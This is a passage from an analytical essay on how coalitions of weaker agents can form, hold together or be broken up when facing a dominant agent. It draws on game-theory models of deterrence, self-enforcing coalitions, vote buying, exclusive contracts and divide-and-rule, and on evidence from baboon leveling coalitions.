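If one member leaves the full coalition, the chance of an attack triples. The member that left is still better off, with an expected loss of 0.40 instead of 0.51, because it no longer has to retaliate so heavily. Side payments can't keep all four members from leaving, because each member's loss would have to be at most 0.40, or 1.60 in total, and the lowest total the group can achieve is about 2.05.

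In this model, splitting the same total capability among more members makes cooperation harder. Two identical members always have a core, while three can have one only if their values of r add up to at least 0.75.

The result depends heavily on what the remaining members do after one leaves. Melin assumes that they stay together. If they split up instead, the member that left would expect to lose 1.18, and no subgroup would do better by leaving the equal division among four. But the threat to split up isn't very believable, because the three would each lose 1.18 by splitting up and 0.80 by staying together. Barrett's countries have the same difficulty punishing a free rider, because the punishment hurts them too.

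A milder collapse is more believable. Once one member has left, a second can lower its expected loss from 0.80 to 0.79 by following. A member who foresaw this would expect to lose 0.51 by staying and 0.79 by leaving, so it would stay. However, the second member gains only 0.01 by leaving, so it would be risky to rely on it doing so.

Melin shows that a group of any size can have a core if one member has a large enough share of the group's capability, of what the group stands to lose, or of both. The other members must all have the same ratio of r to c. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Melin uses plots to show when it holds. When the group as a whole is bad at retaliating, a large stake for the leading member matters most. Extra capability for that member then helps little and can even hurt slightly.

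Suppose one large member has c = 70 and r = 0.7, and three small members each have one twenty-first of both. In the full coalition, before any payments, the large member expects to lose about 2.89 and each small member 0.14. A small member could cut its loss to 0.04 by leaving. But the large member would lose 4.03 if it acted alone, so it is better off paying each small member 0.10 to stay. Its total loss is then about 3.19, and no subgroup can do better by leaving. As in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, the large member pays more than its share, and here it does so voluntarily.

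Melin suggests that this is a reason to expect steadier deterrence from NATO, which the United States leads, than from the European Union, but doesn't test the prediction. If so, the natural organizer of a blocking coalition would be the dominant agent's strongest rival. The other members would then have to trust that rival not to push them out once the danger had passed.

Several of the model's assumptions make agreement easier than it would be in practice. Members know each other's costs exactly and can rely on promised payments. They pay only if an attack comes, so successful deterrence costs them almost nothing. A real coalition has to build weapons or give up trade in advance, and a member who leaves avoids those costs whether or not an attack comes. But the model also has no threshold, so it leaves out the strongest reason a pivotal member has to stay.

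## Whether the members would turn on each other

In Barrett's treaties, a country does better outside the coalition than inside it. But when a coalition wins something that only its members share, such as control of a government or the leader's territory, everyone wants to be in it, and its members want as few partners as possible. Three agents strong enough to stop a leader may refuse to unite because one expects the other two to push it out afterwards.

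*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; journal version 2008) works out which coalitions can survive the danger that their members will turn on each other. In its model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group with more than a fraction α of the total (1/2 under majority rule) can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to one another. When the removals stop, the remaining agents divide a prize in proportion to their power. They can't commit to any other division, or to staying together.

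Weak partners are therefore attractive, as they are under Riker's size principle, because they leave more of the prize for everyone else.

### From one member upward

A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both strong enough to take over and itself self-enforcing. A smaller group Z is strong enough to take over coalition X when P(Z) > α × P(X), where P is a group's total power. The definition refers to itself, so we have to apply it to the smallest coalitions first and work upward.

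A single agent is self-enforcing because it has no partners to push it out. Under majority rule, a pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal. Otherwise, the stronger agent has more than half of the pair's power and removes the weaker one.

A coalition of three can be more stable than a coalition of two. Any two members might have enough power to push out the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because the stronger could then push it out. A coalition of three unequal agents is therefore self-enforcing as long as none of them is stronger than the other two combined. For four or more agents, we have to check every smaller group in the same way.

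If a coalition isn't self-enforcing, several groups inside it may be able to take over and then hold together. The group with the least total power takes over, because any two of these groups have at least one member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the group with less power.

### The leader's fate in two cases

When agents of power 3, 4, 5 and 10 decide by majority rule, none has more than half of the 22 units alone and no pair would last, which leaves the groups of three. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this case with agents of power 2, 4, 7 and 10, whose total is 23.

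| Group of three | Its strongest member against the other two | Self-enforcing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 4, 5 | 5 against 7 | yes |
| 3, 4, 10 | 10 against 7 | no |
| 3, 5, 10 | 10 against 8 | no |
| 4, 5, 10 | 10 against 9 | no |
| 2, 4, 7 | 7 against 6 | no |
| 2, 4, 10 | 10 against 6 | no |
| 2, 7, 10 | 10 against 9 | no |
| 4, 7, 10 | 10 against 11 | yes |

In the first case, the three weaker agents have 12 of the 22 units of power and remove the leader. The leader could invite any two of them to join it against the third, but they refuse because it would then be strong enough to remove them both. The three weaker agents have reason not to turn on one another. If the agents of power 4 and 5 pushed out the agent of power 3, the agent of power 4 would be alone with a stronger partner, so it needs the weakest member for protection.

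In the second case, the three weaker agents have 13 of the 23 units, so they pass the test of strength by a wider margin. They still don't unite, because they know that without the leader, the agent of power 7 would be stronger than the other two together. The agents of power 4, 7 and 10 form the ruling coalition instead and remove the weakest agent.

The leader stays in power in the second case, but its two partners together have 11 units of power to its 10, and neither will help it remove the other. They won't remove the leader either, because the agent of power 7 could then remove the agent of power 4. The leader ends up with 48 percent of the prize and can't get more.

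With powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10, all four agents remain. The three weaker agents could beat the leader by 11 to 10, but the agent of power 6 would then dominate the other two. In any smaller group that included the leader, the leader would hold more than half of the power.

Under majority rule, no agent in this model ends up ruling alone unless it starts with more than half of the power. A weaker leader would need accomplices, and accomplices who look ahead see that it would turn on them next. When the other agents can't trust one another, they usually have to coexist with the leader, and the weakest of them may disappear, but they don't automatically lose to it.

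That depends on everyone looking ahead correctly. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin sideline Trotsky in the 1920s, and Bukharin then helped Stalin sideline Zinoviev and Kamenev. Stalin forced Bukharin out of the Politburo in 1929 and had all three of his former allies killed by 1938. In the model, each would have refused to help Stalin from the start. They may have failed to think far enough ahead or misjudged how strong Stalin would become. The model rules out the second mistake because it fixes everyone's power.

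Acemoglu and colleagues also get their result from a bargaining game, in which randomly chosen agents propose coalitions and the members vote on them. Each round of removals slightly lowers the survivors' payoffs. The game has other equilibria, even when the agents' powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. Some involve strange voting, and a stricter definition of equilibrium excludes them.

### When more power is worse

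Gaining power can make an agent less safe. If the other agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, then, leaving exact ties aside, a fourth agent belongs to the ruling coalition if its power is between 1 and 5, is removed by the other three if its power is between 5 and 12, and removes all three if its power is above 12.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that agents might therefore want to "give up their guns" to become acceptable partners. In this example, a leader with 10 units would have to give up more than half of them, until it was weaker than its strongest rival. That is a large sacrifice for a leader that needs just over two more units to rule alone. Disarming would also work only if the leader couldn't rearm.

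### Size, reserves and higher majorities

When members are nearly equal, a coalition is self-enforcing under majority rule only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15 or, in general, 2ᵏ − 1 members. Any three members can take over a coalition of four or five, and the three strongest can take over a coalition of six, because they have more than half of its power. A coalition of seven holds together because three members are too few to take it over, and a group of four, five or six wouldn't last. The same reasoning rules out every size from 8 to 14.

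This can make a larger coalition easier to form than a smaller one. Suppose a leader of power 350 faces agents of power 100, 101, 102 and 103. All four together could remove the leader, but the three weakest would then remove the strongest of the four. That agent therefore refuses to join, and the leader stays in power. Now suppose a leader of power 650 faces seven agents with powers from 100 to 106. All seven are needed to remove the leader, and they do so, because no smaller group among them could take power afterwards and keep it.

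The exact sizes aren't very reliable, however, because they depend on small differences in power. With perfectly equal members, half of a coalition isn't a majority, and the self-enforcing sizes change to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Three agents of power 100 would break up, while agents of power 100, 101 and 102 would stay together. Nobody can measure the power of states or companies that precisely. The more useful lesson is that a coalition's stability depends on whether the groups inside it could survive by themselves.

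Under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition always stops being self-enforcing when it adds or removes a single member. It therefore cannot safely admit one reserve member in case someone fails to deliver. Suppose the agents of power 3, 4 and 5 admit a fourth, of power 1.5, and remove the leader. The agents of power 1.5, 3 and 4 then have 8.5 of the 13.5 units of power, and none of them is stronger than the other two combined. They push out the agent of power 5, the coalition's strongest member. That agent would foresee this and insist on leaving the newcomer out.

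Requiring a larger majority for removals can make a member less safe. It makes removals harder, but it also keeps small groups from breaking up, and those groups can then remove others. If a removal takes more than 60 percent of the power, agents of power 4 and 5 can form a lasting pair, since the stronger has only 56 percent of the pair's power. In a coalition of 3, 4 and 5, the two together have 75 percent, so they remove the agent of power 3, who was safe under majority rule.

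A higher requirement can even save the leader. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 and a 60 percent rule, the three weaker agents together have only 55 percent of the power and can't remove the leader. If the leader joins the agents of power 3 and 4, it has just under 59 percent of the group's power, too little to remove the other two later. These three form the ruling coalition and remove the agent of power 5, the leader's strongest rival.

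All these results assume a prize that is worth more to each member when fewer share it. Like Riker's principle, they apply only loosely when members mainly want safety. The model fits best when stopping the leader leaves something valuable to divide, such as its territory, customers or machines.

### States that take each other's resources

Balance-of-power theorists ask a similar question about whether states competing for power can all survive without a world government. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, finds that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, even if one state's gain is always another's loss. This conflict helps stability because it gives the other states a reason to stop any one state from gaining too much. Wagner calls systems of three the most stable in a well-defined sense, and three is also a favorable number in the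 model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Among peaceful distributions of power, the more stable ones are unequal.

"Stable" here means that every state can guarantee its own survival. According to *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Wagner shares this definition with the political scientists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call it system stability. They distinguish it from resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others, and conclude that both kinds are possible. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* claims more cautiously that anarchy produces stability in at least one abstract world where nobody enforces agreements from outside.

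One idea in this literature is that a state with exactly half of all resources can stop a war. Suppose states of power 4 and 5 attack a state of power 3, whose forces are busy fighting the state of power 4. The victim can give one unit to the state of power 5, which then has 6 of the 12 units, while the other attacker has 4 and the victim has 2. The large state is now evenly matched with the other two combined, so neither side can beat the other. The two smaller states also can't risk fighting each other, because the large state would have a majority if it gained anything from their war. So the fighting stops, and the victim survives with most of its resources.

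Wagner credits Niou and Robert Powell with pointing this out independently, but adds that the payment has to go through before the other attacker can respond. If that attacker has time to make a counteroffer, it and the victim will prefer to join forces against the state that was about to profit.

This kind of freeze is a precarious way to block a dominant agent, because the blocking coalition has to include every other state and fails as soon as the leader gains one more unit. A leader whose economy grows slightly faster than the others' would soon pass half of the total. The freeze also requires all the states to agree on how much each one has, which is hard for armies and harder for technology.

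The two theories differ mainly in what happens to a loser's power. Acemoglu and colleagues assume it disappears, while in balance-of-power models the winners can take it, which gives states a reason to protect a weak neighbor. In the earlier example, agents have power 2, 4, 7 and 10, and the three strongest remove the weakest. If its two units disappear, the leader has 10 against its partners' combined 11, and the coalition holds. If the leader captures them, it has 12 and can beat both partners together, so they would do better to defend the weakest agent than to help destroy it.

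Wagner makes the same point about allies in general. When states divide up a victim, they can't stop their allies from taking advantage of them, and this helps victims keep their independence. Wagner suggests that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

Captured resources can also ruin a coalition that looked safe. When the agents of power 3, 4 and 5 defeat the leader, they gain its 10 units. If they divide these in proportion to their power, the strongest member goes from 5 units to about 9.2 of the 22, and the coalition still holds. But if that member takes more than 6 of the 10, it has more than half of everything and becomes the next dominant agent, much as the winning coalition members did in Langley's race. Destroying the leader's resources would be safer for the other two than letting their strongest ally seize them.

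### When the outcome of a fight is uncertain

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the stronger side always wins, so a weak agent left alone with a stronger one is sure to lose. If weak agents sometimes win, they may join a coalition even though they know it will break up. In *Coalition formation in the presence of continuing conflict*, the members of the winning coalition fight on until only one is left, yet the two weaker of three players still often combine against the strongest.

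Two weaker players can gain by allying against the strongest, even if they fight each other afterwards. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength, and the players have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. If everyone fights alone, their chances are 18, 32 and 50 percent. If the two weaker players first fight the strongest together, with a combined strength of 7, they win 66 percent of the time and then fight each other. The weakest player's overall chance rises to 24 percent and the middle player's to 42 percent. Each also does better than by joining the strongest, which would give the weakest player 21 percent or the middle player 35 percent.

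A coalition can block a leader without being self-enforcing if its members would rather fight each other later than fight the leader now. They have less reason to prefer the later fight if the strongest member would almost certainly win it, as when one company's AI would be far ahead of the others once the leader was gone. The coalition is also likely to be of little use except for fighting, since members won't share technology or weapons with partners they expect to fight next.

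### Promises

The problem would disappear if members could make binding promises not to turn on each other. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is impossible in politics, because whoever holds power at the time makes the decisions and no contract can bind them. To support their assumption that members' shares depend on their power, they cite studies of coalition governments, in which parties get cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats. These studies are good evidence of how parties share, but weaker evidence on whether they can make binding promises, since parties that could do so might well agree to the same division.

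Binding promises would also help the leader. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the leader needs only one partner to reach a majority. The agent of power 3 can expect 25 percent of the prize in a coalition of the three weaker agents. If the leader could guarantee 30 percent, that agent would have reason to accept, unless the other two could guarantee it more. Binding promises therefore turn the case into an apex game, in which Montero found that the strongest player usually gets a partner. Without them, the three weaker agents stay together partly because none of them believes the leader's offers.

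*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) tested this effect in an experiment where participants played an apex game with one strong player and three weak ones. In some sessions, the players voted on a coalition and a binding division of the prize at the same time. In others, they formed a coalition first and then voted on how to divide the prize, and a division needed more than two thirds of the votes inside the coalition.

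The delay matters when the strong player has more than twice as many votes as a weak one. If the two form a coalition, the strong player has more than two thirds of its votes and can keep the whole prize. A weak player can therefore expect nothing from joining the strong player, but a third of the prize from joining the other two weak players.

The results matched this reasoning. When agreements were binding, extra votes didn't significantly change how often the strong player was in the winning coalition. When the division came later, a strong player with too many votes got into the winning coalition significantly less often and earned less on average. Letting the players announce beforehand how they meant to divide the prize didn't solve the problem. The stakes were only money, but the experiment shows that people avoid a partner who could cheat them.

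Wagner's theory likewise implies that the international system may become less stable if states get better at making binding agreements. Wagner thinks Riker's theory of small winning coalitions goes wrong because it assumes that members can enforce their agreements. A blocking coalition of weaker agents gains if only its members can make believable promises, but it may lose its best protection if the leader can make them too.

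Repeated dealings can replace a contract when a cheater has something to lose later. Ali and Liu (2026) extend the theory of repeated games to coalitions and study schemes in which players' future treatment depends on their past behavior. These schemes can work only if someone can still punish the cheater.

Suppose agents of power 4 and 5 share a prize of 1 every year in proportion to their power. If cheating gets the stronger agent the whole prize once and nothing afterwards, it gains 4/9 this year and loses 5/9 in every later year. It will cooperate if a payment next year is worth at least 4/9 as much to it as the same payment today. But if it can remove its partner for good, it gets the whole prize every year, so it gains by cheating however much it values future payments. A blocking coalition is therefore most at risk when one member is close to the point where the others could no longer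 retaliate.

Outside enforcement has a similar limit. A court can hold companies to a merger agreement or a contract to share chips because the state behind it is much stronger than they are. A coalition of great powers has no such authority above it. An enforcer able to defeat the strongest member could itself become the dominant agent. But an enforcer that controlled an input every member needed might be able to punish a traitor without being the stronger of the two.

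Members can also change the balance of power inside the coalition so that they don't have to trust a promise. Acemoglu and colleagues consider voluntary transfers of power within a coalition as an extension of their model. In the case of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the agent of power 7 could give one unit to the agent of power 2, which would leave the three weaker agents with powers of 3, 4 and 6. Their total would still be 13, but none of them would be stronger than the other two combined, so they could unite and remove the leader. The giver's share of the prize would rise from 33 percent in the coalition with the leader to 46 percent, and the other two would gain as well. The gift has to be something the giver can't take back, such as weapons or machines on the recipient's own territory.

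## How the dominant agent can break the coalition

A coalition that is strong enough, and whose members have no wish to turn on one another, can still fail if the dominant agent pays some of them to leave. Suppose it has m members, needs k of them to hold the block, and each would leave for a payment of p. The leader has to buy enough members to bring the number below k, which costs

(m − k + 1) × p.

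If the block needs three members, each member would leave for a payment of 4, and breaking the block is worth 10 to the leader, the leader's costs are as follows.

| Members | Members the leader must buy | Cost to the leader | Worth paying for a prize of 10? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | no |

The minimum blocking coalition is the cheapest to break. The smallest safe size here is five, and in general it is k plus the number of members the leader could afford to buy. This size grows quickly with the prize. If breaking the block were worth 30 to the leader, it could afford seven members, so the coalition would need ten. An agent close to the threshold may stand to gain far more than that, and there may not be enough other agents in the world to make the coalition safe by size alone.

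### Why spare members are hard to keep

In the formula, p is fixed, but a member's price depends partly on whether it expects the block to fail if it leaves. Suppose the block is worth 6 to each agent and contributing costs 2. A member who knows that the block will fail without it loses 6 and saves 2 by leaving, so its price is 4. In a coalition of five, however, a member who expects the other four to stay would leave without being paid. If two members do so, the coalition is back to three, and the leader can break it by paying one member 4.

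Spare members thus protect against bribery but weaken the incentive to contribute. Which effect matters more depends first on how likely the leader is to try bribery. If five agents benefit, their total gain is 24 when three contribute and 20 when all five do. If the leader breaks a three-member block, the agents' total gain drops to zero, even counting the bribe. The two spare contributors therefore raise the expected total gain if the chance of such an attempt is more than one in six, and a leader who has money and stands to gain a lot will almost certainly make one.

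That only shows that the group should want spare members. Each spare member still needs a reason to stay that doesn't depend on being pivotal, such as a payment from the others or a penalty for leaving. If they have no such reason, the coalition may as well stay at three and try to make each member harder to buy off.

### Outbidding the leader

An organizer who pays members to stay may spend less on a large coalition than on a small one. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows this for two rival vote buyers in a legislature. One buyer makes its offers, and the other sees them and can then make final counteroffers.

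*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) applies the model to seven legislators, four of whom make a majority. If winning is worth 60 to the second buyer, a bare majority of four is very expensive to protect, because the second buyer needs only one of them and the first buyer must therefore pay each of them 60. If the first buyer pays five legislators, the second buyer needs two of them, so 30 each is enough. The table leaves out small amounts for breaking ties. Its last column shows the cost if the legislators oppose the proposal and each wants another 19.5 to vote for it.

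| Size of majority | Votes the rival must buy back | Total cost | Total cost with reluctant members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 240 | 318 |
| 5 | 2 | 150 | 248 |
| 6 | 3 | 120 | 237 |
| 7 | 4 | 105 | 242 |

Willing legislators are cheapest to hold if the buyer pays all seven. When they are reluctant, the seventh costs more to win over than it saves on the others, so the best size is six. If the rival's prize were only 12, a bare majority of reluctant members would be cheapest. (Groseclose and Snyder got one condition for bare majorities wrong, as Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, pointed out, but the reason larger majorities can be cheaper is unaffected.)

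The same calculation applies to a blocking coalition whose organizer, perhaps the leader's strongest rival, pays the others to stay. If the block needs three members and the leader's prize is 10, protecting a coalition of three costs 30 in total, a coalition of four costs 20, and a coalition of five costs about 16.7. The leader can usually make the last offer, since it can keep making offers for as long as the block lasts.

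How the organizer divides the money also matters, because the leader will buy the cheapest members. Paying one member more than the others is therefore a waste. Suppose five members would leave for 1, 3, 5, 5 and 5. The leader can break the block by buying the cheapest three for 9. If the organizer split the same total of 19 equally, each member would cost 3.8 and three would cost 11.4, which is more than the prize. Members who already dislike the leader need less money. In one of Fehrler and Schneider's examples, three legislators who favor the proposal get 8 each and three who oppose it get 39 or 40, so all six cost about the same to buy back.

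Fehrler and Schneider also had students play the two buyers for money, while a computer cast the legislators' votes. The first buyers did buy more than bare majorities, and most of the predicted differences between cases appeared, but the predictions of the exact number of bribes were often wrong. The experiment is decent evidence about how buyers behave, but because a computer cast the votes, it can't show whether real legislators would keep their side of the deal after being bribed.

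A more serious difficulty in applying the model to a block is that it assumes legislators care how they vote but not whether their vote changes the result. This assumption suits a government that would lose a trade deal or an election by deserting its allies, but it fits poorly when a member stays only for fear of what the leader will do if the block fails.

### Offers that cost almost nothing

If members care only about the result, the dominant agent may be able to break the coalition almost for free. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbors who jointly own a green area and vote on whether to sell it cheaply to a developer. The sale needs two votes and would cost each neighbor 10. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus 10 if that vote is decisive.

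If the other two neighbors vote the same way, the third can't change the result and gains a penny by voting yes. If they split, a yes vote causes the sale, but the developer covers that neighbor's loss. Voting yes is therefore better in every case, so all three do. Because no single vote is then decisive, the developer pays only three cents for a decision that costs the neighbors 30. Talking beforehand doesn't help them, because each would still do better by breaking a promise to vote no.

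A leader can use the same trick on the five-member coalition. It offers each member slightly more than 4 for leaving, payable only if exactly three members leave. If exactly three leave, each departure is decisive, and the payment covers the member's loss. Otherwise, a member's departure changes nothing and saves it 2. All five therefore leave, and the leader pays nothing. Coalitions of three or fifty would fail in the same way, so spare members give no protection against such offers. The exception is a coalition in which any one member could block the leader alone. The leader then has to buy everyone, as under a unanimity rule in Dal Bó's model, and every departure is decisive.

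Simpler offers cost more. Dal Bó finds that a buyer who can pay only for a vote, or only for the result, must fully compensate as many members as it needs votes, as in the formula at the start of this section. But even simple offers can be cheap when members don't know one another's losses. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider three members with losses anywhere from 0 to 1, where the buyer needs two votes. Bribing two members costs 2 if the buyer wants to be certain of success. Bribing all three costs only about 8/9, because each then thinks its own vote is less likely to be decisive. They prove that, with equal bribes, a buyer does best to bribe at least about 50 percent more members than it needs, or everyone if there are too few for that. It should bribe more members the more their losses vary, and all of them if the losses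 vary enough.

All these schemes work only if members believe the leader would pay. Dal Bó assumes the leader can commit to paying, perhaps because it wants a reputation for keeping its word. A leader that is about to become unstoppable has little use for that reputation. It could leave the money with someone it can't control, but in the example it would have to set aside 12, enough to cover three decisive departures, to win a prize of 10. And no payment would be enough for a member that expects the leader to destroy it. Offers that depend on being pivotal are therefore more dangerous to a coalition defending a market or a vote than to one defending its members' survival.

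### Exclusive contracts

A leader can also exploit members' doubts about one another before the coalition forms. In 1991, the economist Eric Rasmusen and the legal scholars Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley described how a monopolist can do this to keep a competitor out. The competitor needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If enough buyers sign contracts to deal only with the monopolist, the competitor never enters, and all the buyers go on paying high prices.

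Suppose there are three buyers and the competitor needs two of them to enter. Its entry would save each buyer 9, while keeping it out is worth 15 to the monopolist. If each buyer expects the other two to sign exclusive contracts with the monopolist, refusing is pointless, because one buyer is not enough to bring the competitor in. All three then sign for almost nothing, even though they lose 27 in total and should together be able to outbid the monopolist easily.

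The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended this argument in 2000. Buyers who can coordinate will all refuse a uniform low offer, so the monopolist has to treat them differently. In the example, paying two buyers 9 each would cost 18, more than the 15 the monopolist gains. It does better by approaching them one at a time. The first buyer can hold out for 9, because if it refused, the monopolist would need both of the others and would give up. Once the first has signed, the second knows that if it refuses, the monopolist will pay the third 9 instead. Its refusal can't save the competitor, so it signs for almost nothing. The monopolist keeps the market for about 9 in total.

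Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in *Naked Exclusion*, accepted the correction but emphasized that exclusive contracts normally cost too much to be worth using this way. The contracts work only under limited conditions, one of which is that competitors need a minimum scale. Blocking coalitions usually meet that condition, since a coalition below a certain size can't block the dominant agent.

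Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, find a similar pattern when free agents do better the more others remain free. The principal first makes good offers to several agents at once. It then approaches the rest one by one, with offers close to the low payoff each would get if everyone else had signed. In some equilibria the agents can delay this, but they always give in eventually. Early deserters from a coalition may therefore do quite well, while most of the loss falls on the members who held out.

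*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008) reports experiments that support the importance of coordination. Letting buyers talk made uniform exclusive contracts less effective and forced the seller to offer better terms. The seller excluded the competitor more often when it could make different offers to different buyers, and it used such offers to divide the buyers more often when they could talk. Secret offers weakened the seller, probably because a buyer who can't see that others have good offers has less reason to think they will sign.

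### Divide and rule

The dominant agent can buy off one member of the coalition with money taken from another, so it doesn't need its own. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) uses this to explain how rulers who plunder their countries can stay in power although almost everyone would gain by removing them. Citizens have to cooperate to depose the ruler. If one group proposes it, the ruler taxes that group punitively and gives the proceeds to the group whose help the first group needs.

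In a simplified example, two groups each earn 10 a year and the ruler takes half. Together they could remove the ruler and keep everything. If one group proposes this, the ruler offers to seize that group's 10 and give it to the other group, which would also pay no tax that year. The second group would get 20 this year if it stayed loyal and 10 if it joined the revolt, but staying loyal would mean losing 5 to tax in every later year. If it values each year's income at half the previous year's, those later losses are worth only 5 to it today, so it accepts the offer. If it values each year's income at 80 percent of the previous year's, the losses are worth 20, and the ruler would need more than 10 from another source, such as oil or foreign aid, to keep it loyal.

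Both groups can foresee this, so nobody proposes a revolt and the ruler never has to carry out the threat or pay the bribe. An observer would see a weak ruler, two exploited groups and no resistance, and might wrongly conclude that the groups don't mind. A dominant agent could prevent a block in the same way, by cutting off whichever company or state first suggests one and giving its contracts or territory to the others. This only works if the agent can hurt one member before the rest have joined, so the tactic is most dangerous while the coalition is forming.

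### What the coalition can do

A penalty for leaving is the most direct response, because it gives even a spare member something to lose. In Dal Bó's model, cheap capture disappears once a member's own vote carries a penalty, whatever the result. Suppose each member deposits a sum that it forfeits by leaving. The leader's cheapest plan is usually to buy one more departure than it needs. No single departure is then decisive, so the leader has to pay each deserter only the deposit minus the 2 that the deserter saves. For this plan to cost more than 10, each deposit must be above 7 with three members, about 5.3 with four and 4.5 with five. Adding members can therefore partly substitute for larger deposits, which makes spare members useful again.

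Members who stay in the coalition get their deposits back, so the protection costs them little as long as someone reliable holds the money. Political parties enforce such bargains among legislators, and Dal Bó suggests this is one reason parties are useful. States and rival companies would have to put the deposits somewhere that neither the leader nor a deserter could reach.

Joint retaliation can replace a deposit, but only if the coalition survives the desertion. When a coalition has three members and needs all of them, the block fails if one leaves, and the leader can protect the deserter from the other two. In a coalition of five, the remaining four can still hold the leader back while they cut off the deserter's trade. Retaliation is therefore more believable when the coalition has members to spare, though each of the four would rather leave the punishing to the other three.

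Public commitments help if breaking them is embarrassing or damaging at home. But Dal Bó shows that when committee votes are public, a buyer can see how members vote and pay them for it. He concludes that secret votes are better when members care mainly about the result, and public ones when they answer to constituents. A blocking coalition can rarely hide its members' actions from the dominant agent. A leader under an embargo knows who is still selling to it, whatever the members announce, so secrecy would only hide deserters from their partners.

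Members could also give everyone in the group the right to demand unanimity before it makes any deal with the leader. Dal Bó finds that a buyer can succeed in a committee with this rule only if it gains more than the members lose in total. A blocking coalition would have to make it physically impossible for only some of its members to give the leader what it wants, as when a shared stockpile opens only with everyone's key. A written promise wouldn't be enough, because a member could still desert.

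When members act at the same time, the leader can't deal with them one by one. If every buyer in the exclusive-contract example had to answer at once, after talking with the others, the monopolist would need to pay 18 and would give up. If all members sign a treaty on the same day, the leader also has no lone proposer to punish. However, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that when the leader has already made all its offers openly, small committees cost more to capture if members vote in sequence, while large ones cost more if they vote together.

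The timing of the organizer's offers also matters. Fehrler and Schneider calculate that in a three-member vote where the rival's prize is 2, a buyer who must move first has to spend 5 to be sure of winning. If both sides make their offers at once, the buyer spends 2.25 on average and still wins at least 96 percent of the time. An organizer that hides its members' rewards from the leader can therefore cut the cost of holding the coalition together by more than half, with a small risk that the leader guesses right.

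## Evidence from primates, laboratory groups and European states

Weaker agents sometimes combine against a stronger one in baboon groups, board games and wars between great powers. None of these cases closely resembles an agent about to become unstoppable, but they give some idea of how large such coalitions are in practice, who joins them and how often they fail to form.

### Baboons and macaques

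Male baboons in East Africa sometimes gang up on a higher-ranking male to get access to a fertile female. Biologists call this a leveling coalition if every attacker ranks below the target. Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, worked out when such coalitions should form. They rank the males in a group from 1 downward and assume that each male's share of fertilizations, x, is smaller than that of the male just above him by a constant proportion b:

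xᵢ = (1 − b) × xᵢ₋₁.

If b is 1, the top male fathers all the young, while a value close to 0 means that all the males father about the same number. The value of b tends to be lower when a group has many females or when they are fertile at the same time, since one male can't guard them all.

A coalition must be feasible, meaning strong enough to beat its target, and profitable for every member. "Profitable" is the term used in a later model, *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males* (van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel, 2004). In the 2003 model, a coalition is feasible if its members' shares add up to more than the top male's share. The model assumes that a male's motivation to fight matters more than his physical strength, and that his motivation depends on what he stands to get. A successful coalition makes the shares more equal without changing anyone's rank, so it is profitable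 if every member's share grows.

The strength condition is the same as in the earlier example, where each agent was half as strong as the one above it and no number of rivals could outweigh the leader. Leveling coalitions are therefore impossible if b is 0.5 or more. The profit condition is much stricter. The numbers below are calculated from the paper's equations for a group of 11 males.

| b | Top male's share | Smallest coalition that is strong enough | Smallest that is strong enough and profitable for all its members |
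| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 2 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3 | none |
| 0.5 | 50% | none | none |

When b is 0.3, the second- and third-ranked males could together beat the top male. But both would end up with less if the shares became more equal, because they would lose more to the males below them than they gained from the one above. Without them, a coalition needs six males, those ranked fourth to ninth. When b is 0.4, no coalition is strong enough without the second-ranked male, who would lose by joining.

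The strongest rival may be the most useful member of a blocking coalition but also the least willing to join. A second-ranked baboon, for example, does fairly well under the existing hierarchy. In Melin's model of deterrence, by contrast, a large member had the most reason to hold the group together because it had the most to lose from an attack. The strongest rival's willingness to join depends on whether it would keep its position if the dominant agent won.

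Pandit and van Schaik counted all the coalitions that could work in a group of 11, across all values of b. Coalitions of six were the most common, and the males most often involved ranked around eighth. The field data fit the prediction about rank fairly well. Most participants are middle- or low-ranking, and 83 percent of the coalitions in one study of baboons included males of adjacent ranks. But real coalitions are much smaller than six, with average sizes of 2.11, 2.12 and 2.85 in three studies of baboons and about 2.35 in one of Barbary macaques.

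One possible explanation is that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. Pandit and van Schaik tested this by having each member lose 0.4 percent of the group's fertilizations for every pair of males in the coalition. A coalition of six contains 15 pairs, so each member loses 6 percent, about two thirds of an average male's share. This makes the predicted coalitions smaller, but it also shifts them toward the lowest-ranking males, which doesn't match the observations. They therefore doubt that coordination is the main reason. They suggest that a group may have too few suitable partners, who are mostly males past their prime. Members of a large coalition might also struggle to tell whether they are getting their fair share, since only one of them gets the female each time.

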